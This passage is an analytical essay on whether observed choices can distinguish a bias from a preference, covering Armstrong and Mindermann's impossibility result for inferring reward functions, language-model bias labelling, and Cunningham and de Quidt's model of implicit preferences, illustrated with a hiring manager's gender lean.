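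Real applications are usually harder to compare. One candidate may have a better degree and another more experience, and the manager's principles may not determine how to weigh one against the other. In such cases there may be no fact about which candidate is better by 0.3 points, and the manager may resemble Joe, with the candidate's sex influencing her choice as the cake's position on the counter influences his. None of her choices has to be an error, even if she rejects the pattern they form.

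Fumagalli (2025) defends Hausman's side in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He argues that preferences can qualify as a guide to welfare if they are well informed and sufficiently consistent, whatever psychological process produced them, so nobody has to posit an inner agent. That may answer the objection, but it doesn't help a designer much in modelling the manager. Her bias is consistent, since adding 0.49 points to every man's score still puts all candidates in a single order.

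The requirement of good information is more promising. Fumagalli discusses the economist Douglas Bernheim's proposal that one option is better for a person only if they never choose the other when both are available. If they sometimes choose each, it is indeterminate which is better, unless they made some of the choices after misreading the information they had about the options. The manager picks the man 55% of the time and the woman 45%, so her record alone doesn't determine which choice is better for her. But each time, she also thinks the man is a slightly better fit. If the files show otherwise, and she would have picked the woman had she read them correctly, then picking the man counts as a mistake, and we can say this without assuming she has a hidden ranking. If she reads both files accurately and still leans towards the man, her choice doesn't count as a mistake under this test.

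*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* attributes the differences between rival approaches to the axiom each uses to infer what is good for people from how they behave. Some require that what is good for a person stays the same across contexts, while others rely on consumer sovereignty, which roughly means deferring to the person's own choices. The patched preference model shows why it is hard to do both. When the woman leads by 0.3 points, the model gives the man the higher reward if the manager is rushed and the woman the higher reward if the manager isn't.

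Infante and colleagues would let a designer keep the error model's arithmetic but claim less for the result. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one home to a person who has two, without claiming to have discovered where that person really lives. A designer could likewise set the 0.49 to zero to get a workable model of the manager, as long as nobody presents the result as what she wanted all along.

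## Can behaviour alone tell a bias from a preference?

An observer can't tell from the manager's choices whether the preference model or the error model is correct, and the problem is much more general than these two similar formulas. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any pattern of behaviour fits any reward function if the observer assumes nothing about how the person plans. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

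### One policy, many explanations

The proof gives the observer every advantage. A policy, π, specifies what a person does in every possible situation, including situations that never arise. The observer already knows the whole policy and how the world responds to each action, so further watching would add nothing. What remains is to explain the policy as the result of applying a planner p to a reward function R:

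p(R) = π

R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p has to account for all of the person's skill and biases. Any pair (p, R) that satisfies the equation is compatible with the person's behaviour.

For every policy π and reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns π, so p(R) = π for every R. Whether the manager cares only about qualifications, only about hiring men, or only about the number of vowels in a candidate's name, some planner would therefore produce exactly the decisions she made.

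Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. Behaviour can't reveal whether the same constant has been added to every reward, but this is harmless because the constant doesn't change what a person should do. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer sees a perfectly rational person act in enough different environments. Observing more environments may not settle whether a behaviour reflects a bias or a preference, because the person may be irrational in ways the observer doesn't know.

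A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues limits what an assistant can achieve through caution when it doesn't know which reward function is right. Suppose that by one standard compatible with the manager's behaviour, the best possible shortlists are worth 10 to her and the worst are worth 0. If the assistant's shortlists are worth 7, she loses 3 compared with the best. The reversed standard, on which the best shortlists become the worst, is also compatible with her behaviour, and by that standard she loses 7. The two losses always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the assistant can't rule out losing her at least half the difference in value between the best and worst shortlists.

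Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct using a reward function called R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

| Description of the manager | Reward function | Planner | Status of her lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | R_π | Picks the action with the highest reward | Wanted, like everything she does |
| Fully anti-rational | −R_π | Picks the action with the lowest reward | A mistake, like everything she does |
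| Indifferent | 0 for every action | Follows π whatever the rewards are | Neither, because she wants nothing |

In the anti-rational pair, whatever the manager does has a reward of −1 and every alternative has 0, so a planner that seeks the lowest reward reproduces her behaviour exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann call all three pairs degenerate. An assistant that accepted the fully rational pair would copy the manager, including her lean. If it accepted the anti-rational pair, it would do anything except what she would do, and if it accepted the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

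### Why the simplest pair need not be the right one

When several theories fit the same facts, scientists usually favour the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. An observer using this measure might halve a pair's prior probability for every extra bit in its shortest program.

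Each degenerate pair is almost as simple by this measure as the simplest pair that fits the manager's behaviour, because it is longer by at most a small amount, c. Applying the simplest pair's planner to its reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the fully rational pair, those lines would define a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward.

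This step assumes a programming language that can express such operations briefly. Otherwise the result can fail, since someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is intuitively low, and they acknowledge that how to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

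The step is also not enough to show that Occam's razor favours a degenerate pair. That conclusion requires assuming that the intended pair, the one that matches people's judgements about what the manager wants and where she goes wrong, is considerably more complex than the behaviour it explains. If the shortest program for her behaviour happens to work by applying her real planner to her real reward function, the intended pair could be the simplest of all, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann present the assumption as a conjecture and give several arguments for it.

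One argument is that the intended pair must contain a great deal of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But human behaviour is complex too, so this doesn't establish that the intended pair is more complex than the behaviour. Another is that nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to values, despite thousands of years of interest in human rationality, but this is only weak evidence that no simple way exists.

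A better argument is that people can agree about what somebody did and still disagree about whether it was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the judgement depends on who is judging, choosing one judgement takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain. A referee for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) called the complexity assumption in an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper strong and unjustified, but found it convincing after reading their reply.

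Another result doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite. If (p, R) fits the manager's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because the two reversals cancel out. If she wants the best-qualified candidate under R, then under the reversed pair she wants the worst-qualified one but keeps acting against that preference. The two programs are about equally long, since picking the lowest number takes no more code than picking the highest. An observer who favours simpler programs therefore has little reason to prefer R to −R.

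A designer can exclude the reversed pair by assuming that people are at least weakly rational, and hardly anyone would object. But this assumption doesn't settle whether the manager's lean is a preference or an error. The preference model and the error model both describe a mostly competent person, and moving her half-point bonus for men from the reward function to the planner barely changes the length of the program. For unendorsed reactions, the difficult choice is therefore between two sensible explanations.

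Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a program's running time counts as well as its length, the indifferent pair is still near the minimum, and so are the other two if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards. Penalising complexity only in the reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero. Penalising it only in the planner favours the other two, whose planners look for the highest or lowest number. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a designer could then combine them, for example by treating the manager as indifferent in some situations and fully rational in others.

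### Does the argument prove too much?

If Occam's razor fails here, it might seem to fail in physics as well. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and this has degenerate versions too, such as an empty starting state with a single law that whatever in fact happens will happen. Yet physicists still find useful laws, so perhaps an observer could find the manager's values in the same way.

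The comparison overlooks how the explanation will be used. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers a rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions, and points out that anyone who only wants predictions could use either theory, so it doesn't matter which is more probable. Reward functions that predict the same behaviour are not interchangeable, because an assistant that acts on one may do the opposite of what it would do if it acted on another. This reply is incomplete, since physicists also want to know what would have happened under different starting conditions, and they can't learn this from the degenerate law. But they can often test such claims by setting up those conditions, whereas the observer here already knows what the manager would do in every situation and still doesn't know what she wants.

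Another NeurIPS referee objected that the ambiguity of reward functions is well known and that existing techniques still perform well enough. The objection is fair if the aim is to reproduce an expert's skill, because any compatible pair can do that. But reproducing the manager's behaviour doesn't help her, because it includes the reaction she wants to be rid of.

### A shorter argument from information

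Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, reach the central point more quickly by using entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A person's reward function and planner together determine their policy, but the policy doesn't determine the reward function and planner. So an observer who knows nothing yet has more to learn about the pair than about the policy:

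H(R, p) > H(π)

Suppose the manager either likes hiring men or is neutral, and her planner is either accurate or skewed towards men. The liking and the skew have equal effects, and all four combinations are equally likely, so the observer starts with two bits of uncertainty. But they produce only three patterns of behaviour. A neutral manager with an accurate planner shows no lean towards men. A manager with both the liking and the skew leans twice as far as one with only the liking or only the skew. Those last two cases produce the same behaviour, which therefore has a probability of one half. The entropy of the behaviour is 1.5 bits, half a bit less than the observer needs to identify the combination.

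If the manager shows no lean or a double lean, the observer can work out both her reward function and her planner. If she shows a single lean, it is equally likely that she likes hiring men or that she makes a systematic mistake, and recording another thousand decisions would not change those probabilities. The observer would need one more bit of information to tell which is true. If they knew that her planner was accurate, they could infer that she likes hiring men.

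This argument is easier to follow than the proof about program length, but it establishes less. It shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine which pair is correct. An observer could still settle on one without more data by always picking the simplest compatible pair, and only the conjecture about complexity gives a reason to expect that choice to be wrong.

The missing information has to come from normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error, because observed behaviour can't supply them. Gorman and Armstrong compare these assumptions to labels in machine learning, which people attach to some examples so that a system can learn from them. Their examples range from the obvious assumption that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry to a person's wish to "remove any unconscious prejudices and fears within me". A designer who accepted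 this last assumption would attribute the manager's lean to the planner. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of assumptions would be too complex to write by hand.

### Three prices for chocolate

People judge whether each other's behaviour reflects a bias or a preference all the time, and they often agree. Since the impossibility result applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Armstrong's *Three anchorings* illustrates this with three situations in which a single detail changes how much someone will pay for chocolates.

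In the first, the buyer looks at the last two digits of their social security number and considers whether they would pay that amount. They then name the price they would really pay, and higher digits lead to higher prices. Almost everyone regards this anchoring as a bias, and nobody argues that people value paying prices close to numbers they have just seen.

In the second situation, one seller is ordinarily polite and the other is very rude. Armstrong expects people to pay the rude seller less and to disagree about whether this is a bias. The seller's manners don't affect the chocolate, but there are reasons to consider manners when dealing with other people. In the third situation, one batch is delicious and the other is disgusting. People will pay more for the delicious one, and almost everyone would call that a preference.

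If each of the three details raised the price from $2 to $4, nobody could tell from the prices alone that one effect was an error, one was a preference and one was open to dispute. People judge the effects differently because of what they think ought to matter when they buy chocolate. Armstrong didn't run the experiments with the rude seller or the bad chocolate, but his argument relies only on the fact that people would judge the effects differently.

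As with anchoring, a single detail changes the manager's decision, in this case the candidate's sex. People who think sex is as irrelevant to engineering as a social security number is to chocolate will call this a bias. Someone who thinks men and women suit different jobs might call it a reasonable preference. Agreement that anchoring is a bias is unusually strong because nobody has a stake in defending random numbers. Many people have defended discrimination, so general agreement is a less reliable guide to prejudice, and it can change over time.

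### Could a few examples be enough?

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which designers need to supply only a few assumptions. For example, they might label anchoring in one experiment as a bias and add that people are at least weakly rational. These assumptions contain little information themselves, but they could help a system interpret a vast amount of human writing, including psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. Once the system has a rough idea of what people mean by a preference, it can use this writing to refine that idea.

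Giving the system more text would not be enough, because writing is also behaviour. One of the simplest explanations of a psychology paper is that its authors are perfectly rational and wanted to produce those words, much as a dishonest politician makes a speech for its effect. The system can learn about biases from the paper only if it already has some idea of what a bias is, which the initial labels are meant to provide.

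In the pessimistic scenario, they fail because preferences and biases don't form two distinct groups. The brain reuses the same mechanisms for different purposes, as when moral ideas about purity draw on disgust. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste. He lists racial bias, hindsight bias (overestimating how predictable an event was), the illusion of control and naive realism as quite different from anchoring and from each other. Some biases may therefore resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. A system that learned from examples of anchoring might classify new cases of anchoring correctly but misclassify racial bias. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier whose training examples left the borderline cases ambiguous.

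Racial bias is hard to classify on either of Armstrong's accounts. In 2020 he described it as unlike anchoring, so labels for anchoring may not extend to it. His 2021 classification gives prejudice the form of a preference, so a system that sorts by form would group it with tastes. Designers would probably have to label it separately. One reader noted that racial bias often shows up in what people do but not in what they approve of, and suggested using that difference, which would add evidence beyond behaviour.

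People can interpret each other, so a system might instead learn the mental model they use to do so. Optimistically, a few examples would be enough to identify this model. But it may be just as entangled with the rest of the brain as preferences are, in which case isolating it raises the same problem.

### What language models change

Language models have made the optimistic scenario look much more plausible. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used one to label cognitive biases in 1,532 persuasive comments that AI accounts had posted on Reddit. The categories included confirmation bias and judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The model's labels agreed with those of two human raters at 0.895 and 0.920 on kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two raters agreed with each other at 0.835. The raters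 were correcting the model's labels rather than starting afresh, so the model's scores are an upper bound on how well it would match independent judgements. Even so, the raters would have had to make far more corrections if the model couldn't recognise these biases.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used such judgements in training in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. A language model estimated how likely each choice between two answers was to reflect a cognitive bias, and the training procedure gave suspect choices less weight. Although the researchers had deliberately made biased choices outnumber unbiased ones by three to one, models trained with this weighting preferred unbiased answers more often than models trained without it.

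For some types of bias, the detector systematically gave the opposite of the right answer, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find these cases and reverse its answers. This is close to Armstrong's optimistic scenario. The language model had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about biases, and a few labels were enough to show whether to accept or reverse its judgements. A preference for simpler explanations can't be relied on to make that choice.

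However, Horter and colleagues left out examples of stereotyping because they considered it a social bias rather than a cognitive one. That excludes the manager's case. Many of the biases they kept are errors by a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. For example, a woman can't be more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. But no rule of probability makes it a mistake to prefer hiring men. A model could identify every error of reasoning in the dataset and still have no basis for determining whether the manager's tendency to favour men is also an error.

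A model may also recognise a bias in a text without knowing how people behave. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' predictions with a large dataset of human decisions, and found that the models, including GPT-4o, expected people to choose more rationally than they did. People make the same mistake about each other, so the models seem to have learned how people think about other minds, including this mistake. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was the best of the models tested at reproducing people's biased choices, while the newer GPT-5 was the weakest. Newer models have since surpassed those in both studies, but the second study suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily be better at predicting biased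 choices.

None of this contradicts the impossibility result, which applies to an observer who makes no normative assumptions. Human writing contains many such assumptions, and a language model learns to apply them when it learns to predict what people would call a bias. This resolves much of the practical worry about textbook errors, because people largely agree that they are errors. But a designer who treats the model's label as a fact about what somebody wants is adopting the assumptions of whoever wrote the training text.

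A general label also can't show whether a person endorses the behaviour it describes. "Gender bias" fairly describes the manager's record whether it dismays her or she privately stands by it, but she would want an assistant to correct for it only if it dismays her.

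## Can choices alone reveal two layers of preference?

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how a person chooses. In *Implicit Preferences*, Cunningham and de Quidt (2022) show that with two modest assumptions, some patterns of choice reveal that a person has two opposing preferences about the same thing, which they call explicit and implicit. Their method uses ordinary decisions and, unlike the IAT, doesn't need response times. It can detect the implicit preference and its direction, but can't show whether the person wants to have that preference.

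### Choices that go in a circle

The example in *Implicit Preferences* is also a hiring manager, but a different person from the woman in the earlier sections. He compares candidates two at a time. Each is a man or a woman, and each has an MBA or a PhD. If the qualifications match he picks the woman, and if they differ he picks the man. Writing ≻ for "he picks the first over the second", his four choices are

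female MBA ≻ male MBA ≻ female PhD ≻ male PhD ≻ female MBA

The chain begins and ends with the female MBA. No reward function that gives each candidate a fixed number can produce this chain, because she would have to score higher than herself. The earlier manager's error model can't produce it either, because it also gives each candidate a fixed total.

Cunningham and de Quidt expect similar circles in other areas of life. For example, someone might choose the diet version of a drink over the sugary version, but choose a sugary drink over a diet one whenever the two also differ in some other way.

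### The model and its assumptions

The model describes each option as a bundle of attributes, each with two possible values, coded as 1 and −1. The value of an option x depends partly on the option z that the person compares it with:

u(x, z) = v(x) + Σ xᵢ · κᵢ · θᵢ(x, z)

The explicit value, v(x), doesn't depend on the alternative. The sum runs over the attributes, and xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, here 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The implicit preference κᵢ (kappa) is 1, 0 or −1, and θᵢ (theta) is how much influence it has in this comparison. Their product corresponds to k · a in the separate-component model, except that the influence depends on the pair of candidates, not on haste.

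Suppose the manager gives women an explicit edge of 1, values the two qualifications equally and has an implicit preference for men. The implicit preference has an influence of 0.2 when the candidates differ only in sex and 0.8 when their qualifications differ too. It raises the man's value and lowers the woman's by that amount, so the gap between them changes by twice as much. If both candidates have MBAs, the man's advantage is −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, and the manager picks the woman. If the man has an MBA and the woman has a PhD, his advantage is −1 + 1.6 = 0.6, and the manager picks the man.

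If the influence could take any value in any comparison, the formula would fit almost anything. Cunningham and de Quidt restrict it with two assumptions:

- **Equivalence:** influence depends only on which attributes the two options share and which they don't. Sex therefore matters as much between a male MBA and a female PhD as between a male PhD and a female MBA.
- **Dilution:** an implicit preference about an attribute never loses influence when further attributes differ alongside it, and it may gain some.

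When a woman with a Harvard PhD is compared with a man, an implicit preference for men has the least influence if he also has a Harvard PhD, more if he has a Harvard MBA, and more again if he has a Yale MBA. The reasoning in *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice*, an earlier version of the work, is that mixing attributes makes a decision less "revealing" about a person's preferences. Dilution doesn't determine whether the influence is greater when the man has a Harvard MBA or a Yale PhD, because each differs from her in a way that the other doesn't.

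Dilution also determines which preference counts as implicit. If the implicit preference had less influence when attributes were mixed, the manager's choices would fit an explicit preference for men and an implicit one for women. With an explicit edge of 1 for men, an implicit edge of 2 for women, and influence falling from 0.8 to 0.2, the results are 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the same as before. So inferring the direction of the implicit preference from the choices requires a psychological assumption about how mixing attributes changes its influence.

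### What the theorem says

According to the main theorem in *Implicit Preferences*, a set of choices fits a proposed set of implicit preferences unless the choices contain a circle that contradicts all the proposed preferences at once. A circle contradicts an implicit preference for men if every comparison that men win can be paired with one they lose in which the preference had at least as much influence. If the proposal is that a person has no implicit preferences, any circle contradicts it. The proof writes the choices and assumptions as a list of inequalities, which has a solution unless some weighted combination of them contradicts itself.

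In the manager's circle, the manager chooses the woman in the two comparisons where only sex differs, and the man in the two where qualifications differ too. Because of Dilution, sex has at least as much influence when qualifications also differ. The manager therefore can't have an implicit preference for women or be implicitly neutral about sex, which leaves only an implicit preference for men. A preference about qualifications can't explain the circle, because qualifications have equal influence in the two comparisons where they differ, and the MBA wins one while the PhD wins the other.

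Some circles of choices don't fit any implicit preferences. Suppose the manager picked the woman when both candidates had MBAs, the man when both had PhDs, the MBA when both were men and the PhD when both were women. Any implicit influence of gender would help the winner in one of the first two choices and hurt the winner equally in the other, and the same would be true of degree in the last two. These influences would cancel out and couldn't explain the circle, so the model would be wrong about him.

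A person can also have an implicit preference without choosing in a circle. If the manager valued a PhD 0.7 more than an MBA, the male MBA's advantage over the female PhD would be 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the manager would pick the female PhD. All four choices would then fit a single ranking: female PhD, male PhD, female MBA, male MBA. His implicit preference would be as strong as before, but these choices wouldn't reveal it. Cunningham and de Quidt therefore recommend using options that the person is nearly indifferent between. The earlier manager wouldn't produce this circle either, because she tends to favour men even when qualifications match.

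### Three explanations of the same choices

The formula defines an implicit preference by its effect on choices, so it does not specify what causes the preference. Cunningham and de Quidt derive the formula from three psychological explanations.

The manager may prefer men but follow a rule against choosing a man over an equally qualified woman. The rule might be his own or his employer's. The Norwegian School of Economics, for example, routinely says in job advertisements that it will give preference to women if qualifications are equivalent. When qualifications differ, the rule doesn't apply, so he picks the man.

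He may instead prefer men but want other people, or his own future self, to believe that he prefers women. Choosing a man over an otherwise identical woman would reveal his preference. If the candidates' qualifications also differ, an observer can't tell how much their sex affected the choice. For an observer who is equally uncertain about his attitudes to sex and to qualifications, such a choice reveals 1/√2, or about 71%, as much about his attitude to sex as a choice between otherwise identical candidates. This assumes that the observer expects him to be indifferent between the candidates and doesn't suspect him of managing his reputation. Otherwise the choice can reveal more, as when someone picks a man with a PhD over a woman with a Nobel prize.

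The third possibility is an unconscious association between men and merit, which the manager would correct for if he could isolate it. Cunningham (2017) argues in *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)*, a guide for general readers, that there are many reasons to think such influences are strong. The model treats the manager as two reasoners. The first, pre-conscious reasoner gives each candidate an overall value that includes the association. The second, conscious reasoner sees only these values but knows that associations with sex are irrelevant to the job. When the candidates differ only in sex, any gap between their values that isn't already accounted for must come from the association, so the second reasoner can ignore it. When their qualifications differ too, some of the gap might reflect a relevant difference in qualifications. If the second reasoner is equally uncertain about the associations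 with sex and with qualifications, half of the association with men remains in its judgment.

With suitable numbers, all three explanations give exactly the same totals as the earlier example.

| Explanation | What he wants | What interferes | Man's advantage, same qualification | Man's advantage, different qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Men, by 0.6 | A penalty of 1.2 for breaking the rule | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | 0.6 |
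| Reputation | Men, by 3.5 | A reputational cost of 4.1, falling to 2.9 | 3.5 − 4.1 = −0.6 | 3.5 − 2.9 = 0.6 |
| Association | Women, by 0.6 | An association with men worth 2.4, of which none or half gets through | −0.6 | −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6 |

In the last row, the manager needs a conscious reason to favour women, because without one, ignoring the association would leave him indifferent between equally qualified candidates.

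An assistant that tried to give the manager what he wants would favour men under the first two explanations and women under the third. Watching him choose between more pairs of these candidates would not help it decide. Even if the assistant knew that the rule explanation was correct, it might not know whom to favour. *Implicit Preferences* describes the preference for men as his true one. But if the rule is his own moral commitment, Bratman's theory suggests that the rule represents where he stands, and his preference for men is an unendorsed reaction. If his employer imposed the rule, it may be no evidence of his values.

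The association explanation is guaranteed to satisfy Dilution only if there are exactly two attributes, as in the example, or if at most one attribute has an association or needs correcting. Suppose the manager also wants to ignore his associations with accents. If applicants differ only in sex and qualifications, half of his association with men still affects his choice. If they also differ in accent, he wants to ignore two of the three differences, and the share falls to a third, although Dilution requires that it not fall. Real applicants differ in many ways that may trigger associations, so the method is weakest for the explanation closest to implicit bias.

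Even the direction of an inferred implicit preference can be misleading. If the manager thought his associations deserved more weight than they were getting, an apparent implicit preference for men could come from an unconscious association that favoured women.

The explanations make different predictions when there are more than two candidates. The association explanation depends on which candidates he sees, because each additional value helps him work out where his associations lie, while the rule and reputation explanations depend on which candidate he picks and which he rejects. The model covers only pairs, but choices from longer shortlists might help distinguish the explanations. Those choices still wouldn't show whether he endorses a rule he follows.

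### Other ways to get a circle

In several theories, the weight of an attribute depends on how widely it varies among the options. These theories can't explain the manager's circle, because all four comparisons are between one man and one woman. Inattention is also an unlikely explanation, because a more complicated comparison might make him give less weight to sex but wouldn't normally reverse his preference.

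He might also be inferring what a qualification is worth from the candidates who hold it. If he prefers women but believes that qualifications are more valuable when men tend to hold them, he might see a male MBA and a female PhD and conclude that the MBA is worth more. Cunningham and de Quidt consider this implausible, since being male would have to count against a person but in favour of their degree. They add that people can learn little this way about familiar attributes.

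Chance is a more serious alternative explanation for circular choices. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the four pairs would choose in a full circle, in either direction, one time in eight. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered data from more than 20 studies of circular choices and concluded that unambiguous evidence of them in individuals was lacking.

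Combining different people's choices can also make it look as if someone chose in a circle when nobody did. A person with a consistent ranking can make at most three of the four choices in the manager's circle, so in a group of such people, all four choices could each have up to 75% support. To establish that someone did choose in a circle, researchers have to find average support above 75% across the four choices or observe the same person making all four.

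### Charity, welfare and hiring

Cunningham and de Quidt tested for circles within individuals using data that Christine Exley published in 2016. Participants chose between lotteries and sure payments, with the money going to themselves, a charity or, in one experiment, another participant. They tended to accept more risk when it favoured themselves and less when it favoured the charity. The reanalysis covered 86 people, each with seven chances to produce a circle. Circles that revealed an implicit preference for the selfish option appeared in 18% of cases, compared with 10% for the safe option and 5% for the risky one. In a simulation of people answering at random, each type appeared in 8.3% of cases.

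The researchers classified 44 people (51%) as implicitly selfish because they produced at least one selfish circle. About 45% of people answering at random would also produce at least one, given seven independent chances of 8.3% each. The stronger result is that 33 people (38%) produced at least two selfish circles, compared with about 11% expected from random answers.

However, participants never faced the choices that would have revealed implicit generosity, so the data can't show whether some people have it. The selfish circles also depend on a choice that the researchers inferred by assuming that preferences between payments stay the same when both payments shrink by the same proportion.

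The evidence on risk is weaker. Of the 26 people who leaned only towards safety, just 11 did so more than once, as did just four of the 13 who leaned only towards risk.

In a separate task, implicitly selfish participants were about 17 percentage points more likely to exploit uncertainty about whether a selfish choice would hurt someone else, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. This weakly supports the explanation based on concern for reputation or self-image. However, participants with an implicit preference for safety were also more likely to exploit the uncertainty, so the behavior may partly reflect attitudes to risk.

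The method also works with amounts of money, which can reveal a change in the strength of a preference even when the choices don't form a circle. In a 2013 experiment by Christopher DeSante, 753 Americans each saw two fictitious welfare applications side by side and divided up to $1,500 between the applicants, with any remainder going towards reducing the government's deficit. The applicants' names suggested that they were Black or white. Giving a Black applicant less than the white applicant beside her suggests racial bias more clearly than giving little to two Black applicants, which could have many explanations. Cunningham and de Quidt therefore assumed that an implicit racial preference has more influence when both applicants are of the same race.

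When participants knew nothing about the applicants' work ethic, the fitted amounts in mixed-race pairs were $595 for Black applicants and $551 for white applicants. In same-race pairs, they were about $559 for Black applicants and $586 for white applicants. From mixed-race to same-race pairs, the gap shifted by $71 in favour of white applicants (p = .02). Among participants who were told about work ethic, it shifted by $66 (p = .08).

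These results suggest an average implicit preference for white applicants, but because each participant judged only one pair, the results don't show which participants had it. The names might have signalled social class as well as race. The results also don't show whether participants were hiding a preference or failing to correct for an association.

An experiment on hiring suggests that an implicit preference may be a belief. *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination* (Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a study designed to rule out discrimination based on taste. Some participants discriminated even when their choices clearly revealed gender-biased beliefs. Others, the implicit discriminators, did so only when their choices were less revealing. If an implicit discriminator's belief is false, the error model fits, even though the lean appears in the formula as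 a preference.

In *How can we detect hidden forms of gender discrimination?*, Barron and colleagues suggest that employers commit to how they will weigh criteria before they receive any information about the candidates. The manager who chooses in a circle would have to decide in advance how much an MBA is worth compared with a PhD. If he kept to that decision, he could no longer use a difference in qualifications to favour the man. His employer could impose this requirement without knowing whether he was hiding a preference, failing to correct for an association or acting on a false belief.

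## What further evidence could separate a bias from a preference?

Choices can show that a person has two opposing preferences, but not which one the person endorses. To find out which one the manager endorses, a designer could build in a theory of how she goes wrong, ask her what she approves of, let her revise her decisions, or ask onlookers what she really values. All of these methods rely on assumptions that can't be inferred from her choices, and those assumptions are less reliable for prejudice than for ordinary mistakes.

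### Specifying the error in advance

A designer who knows what kinds of mistakes a person makes can look for them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) did this for false beliefs and temptation.

They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply the value falls. Suppose that k is 1 and that a diner values a doughnut at 4 and a vegetarian meal at 6. The doughnut shop is five steps away and the vegetarian café is seven, so the doughnut counts for 4/6, or 0.67, and the meal for 6/8, or 0.75. The diner sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, though, the doughnut counts for its full 4 and the meal, still two steps away, for 6/3, or 2, so the diner goes in.

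This diner is "naive" because they didn't foresee the change of mind. A "sophisticated" diner with the same tastes would foresee it and take a longer route that avoids the shop.

The algorithm starts with many possible diners, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, how steeply they discount future rewards, whether they foresee temptation and how randomly they act. It then raises the probability of those who would have been likely to take the observed route. A diner who heads for the café and ends up eating doughnuts probably either didn't foresee the temptation or acts very randomly. A detour past a noodle shop that has closed is more ambiguous, because the diner may have been avoiding temptation or may not have known about the closure.

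In one record, the diner ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, whereas a model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They told 120 participants that the diner knew the area, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the first route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background, and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The algorithm gave its highest scores to the same three kinds of explanation. Of 50 people asked about the record of three trips, 54% thought the diner preferred the café.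 This suggests that many people don't just count choices, though the split is too close to even to establish what most people would say.

Temptation is relatively easy to detect because it produces inconsistencies, such as a change of mind near the shop. The manager's half-point lean towards men is consistent, so a system that allowed for both a preference for men and an error in their favour still couldn't tell which one explained it.

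A system could learn more if the manager asked a colleague to remove the names from applications before she read them. It could take this as evidence that she didn't want her tendency to favor men to affect her decisions. But a manager who preferred to hire men might make the same request because she feared a lawsuit.

Even for temptation, the method assumes that the undiscounted values are the person's real ones. In an interview with Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Evans described someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Going to the party could be the result of a bias, or the person might value living for the moment. He thought telling the two apart was difficult or even impossible in general.

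In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) studied whether a system could learn people's errors from data instead. One way to do this is to observe people in tasks where the designer already knows what they want, so that any consistent departure from it must be an error. For example, an employer could pay the manager a bonus for every correct guess about which of two past recruits had performed better. If she still leaned towards men, doing so would cost her money. In Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues' game, the participants who favoured the group with the better reputation made this kind of mistake. But applying the result to the manager's own hiring requires assuming that she makes the same error when nobody has told her what to aim for.

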